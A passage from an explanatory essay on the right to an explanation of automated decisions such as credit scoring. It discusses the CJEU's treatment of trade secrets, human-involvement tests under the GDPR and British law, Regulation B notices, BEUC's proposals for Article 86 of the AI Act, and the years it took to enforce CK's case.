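The CJEU rejected a general exclusion for trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see. The same applies to information about other customers, such as the comparison scores that the Vienna expert wanted. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025), whose author works at an intellectual property firm, argues that laws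 that automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure need revision.

This is a reasonable compromise, since most people need the reasons for one decision and not the whole model. A lender can tell a customer that her debts were too high without publishing the weight of every factor. But, as the Vienna court worried, the customer may be unable to discover that the company's explanation is false, because the evidence goes to an authority. She then depends on that authority having the time and expertise to test the model.

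### Duties that are easy to avoid or meet on paper

The protections in the GDPR and the British Act both depend on how much a human contributed to the decision, which gives organisations a reason to put someone nominally in charge. The SCHUFA ruling limits this by making the test how strongly the decision depends on the score, while the British test is whether the human involvement is meaningful. Claimants rarely have the facts needed for either test, such as how often caseworkers overrule the system and how long they spend on each file. A right that applied to every significant decision would avoid this problem. Article 86 comes closer to that, but only for the systems on its list.

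A notice can also comply with a rule and tell the reader very little. The commentary on Regulation B doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. An applicant given that reason can't tell whether she has lived at her address too briefly or the lender has the wrong date. Short notices are useful because she can read four phrases in seconds and ask about the one that looks wrong. Adding the recorded value, such as "length of residence: 3 months", would take little space and let her spot an error at once.

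BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, similarly warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without clear guidelines, Article 86 of the AI Act could become a purely formal obligation. It wants explanations to cover the specific data used and how those data led to the outcome, and to help people recognise a breach of the Act that they could report. It also recommends that organisations explain significant decisions without being asked, and promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain. Automatic explanations would help people who don't know that an AI system was involved and so wouldn't think to ask.

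Even a strong right to an explanation can take years to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision found that the company had already done enough. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had won in the Austrian court. People who request an explanation now can cite the CJEU's ruling in their first letter, and the GDPR normally gives the company one month to reply.
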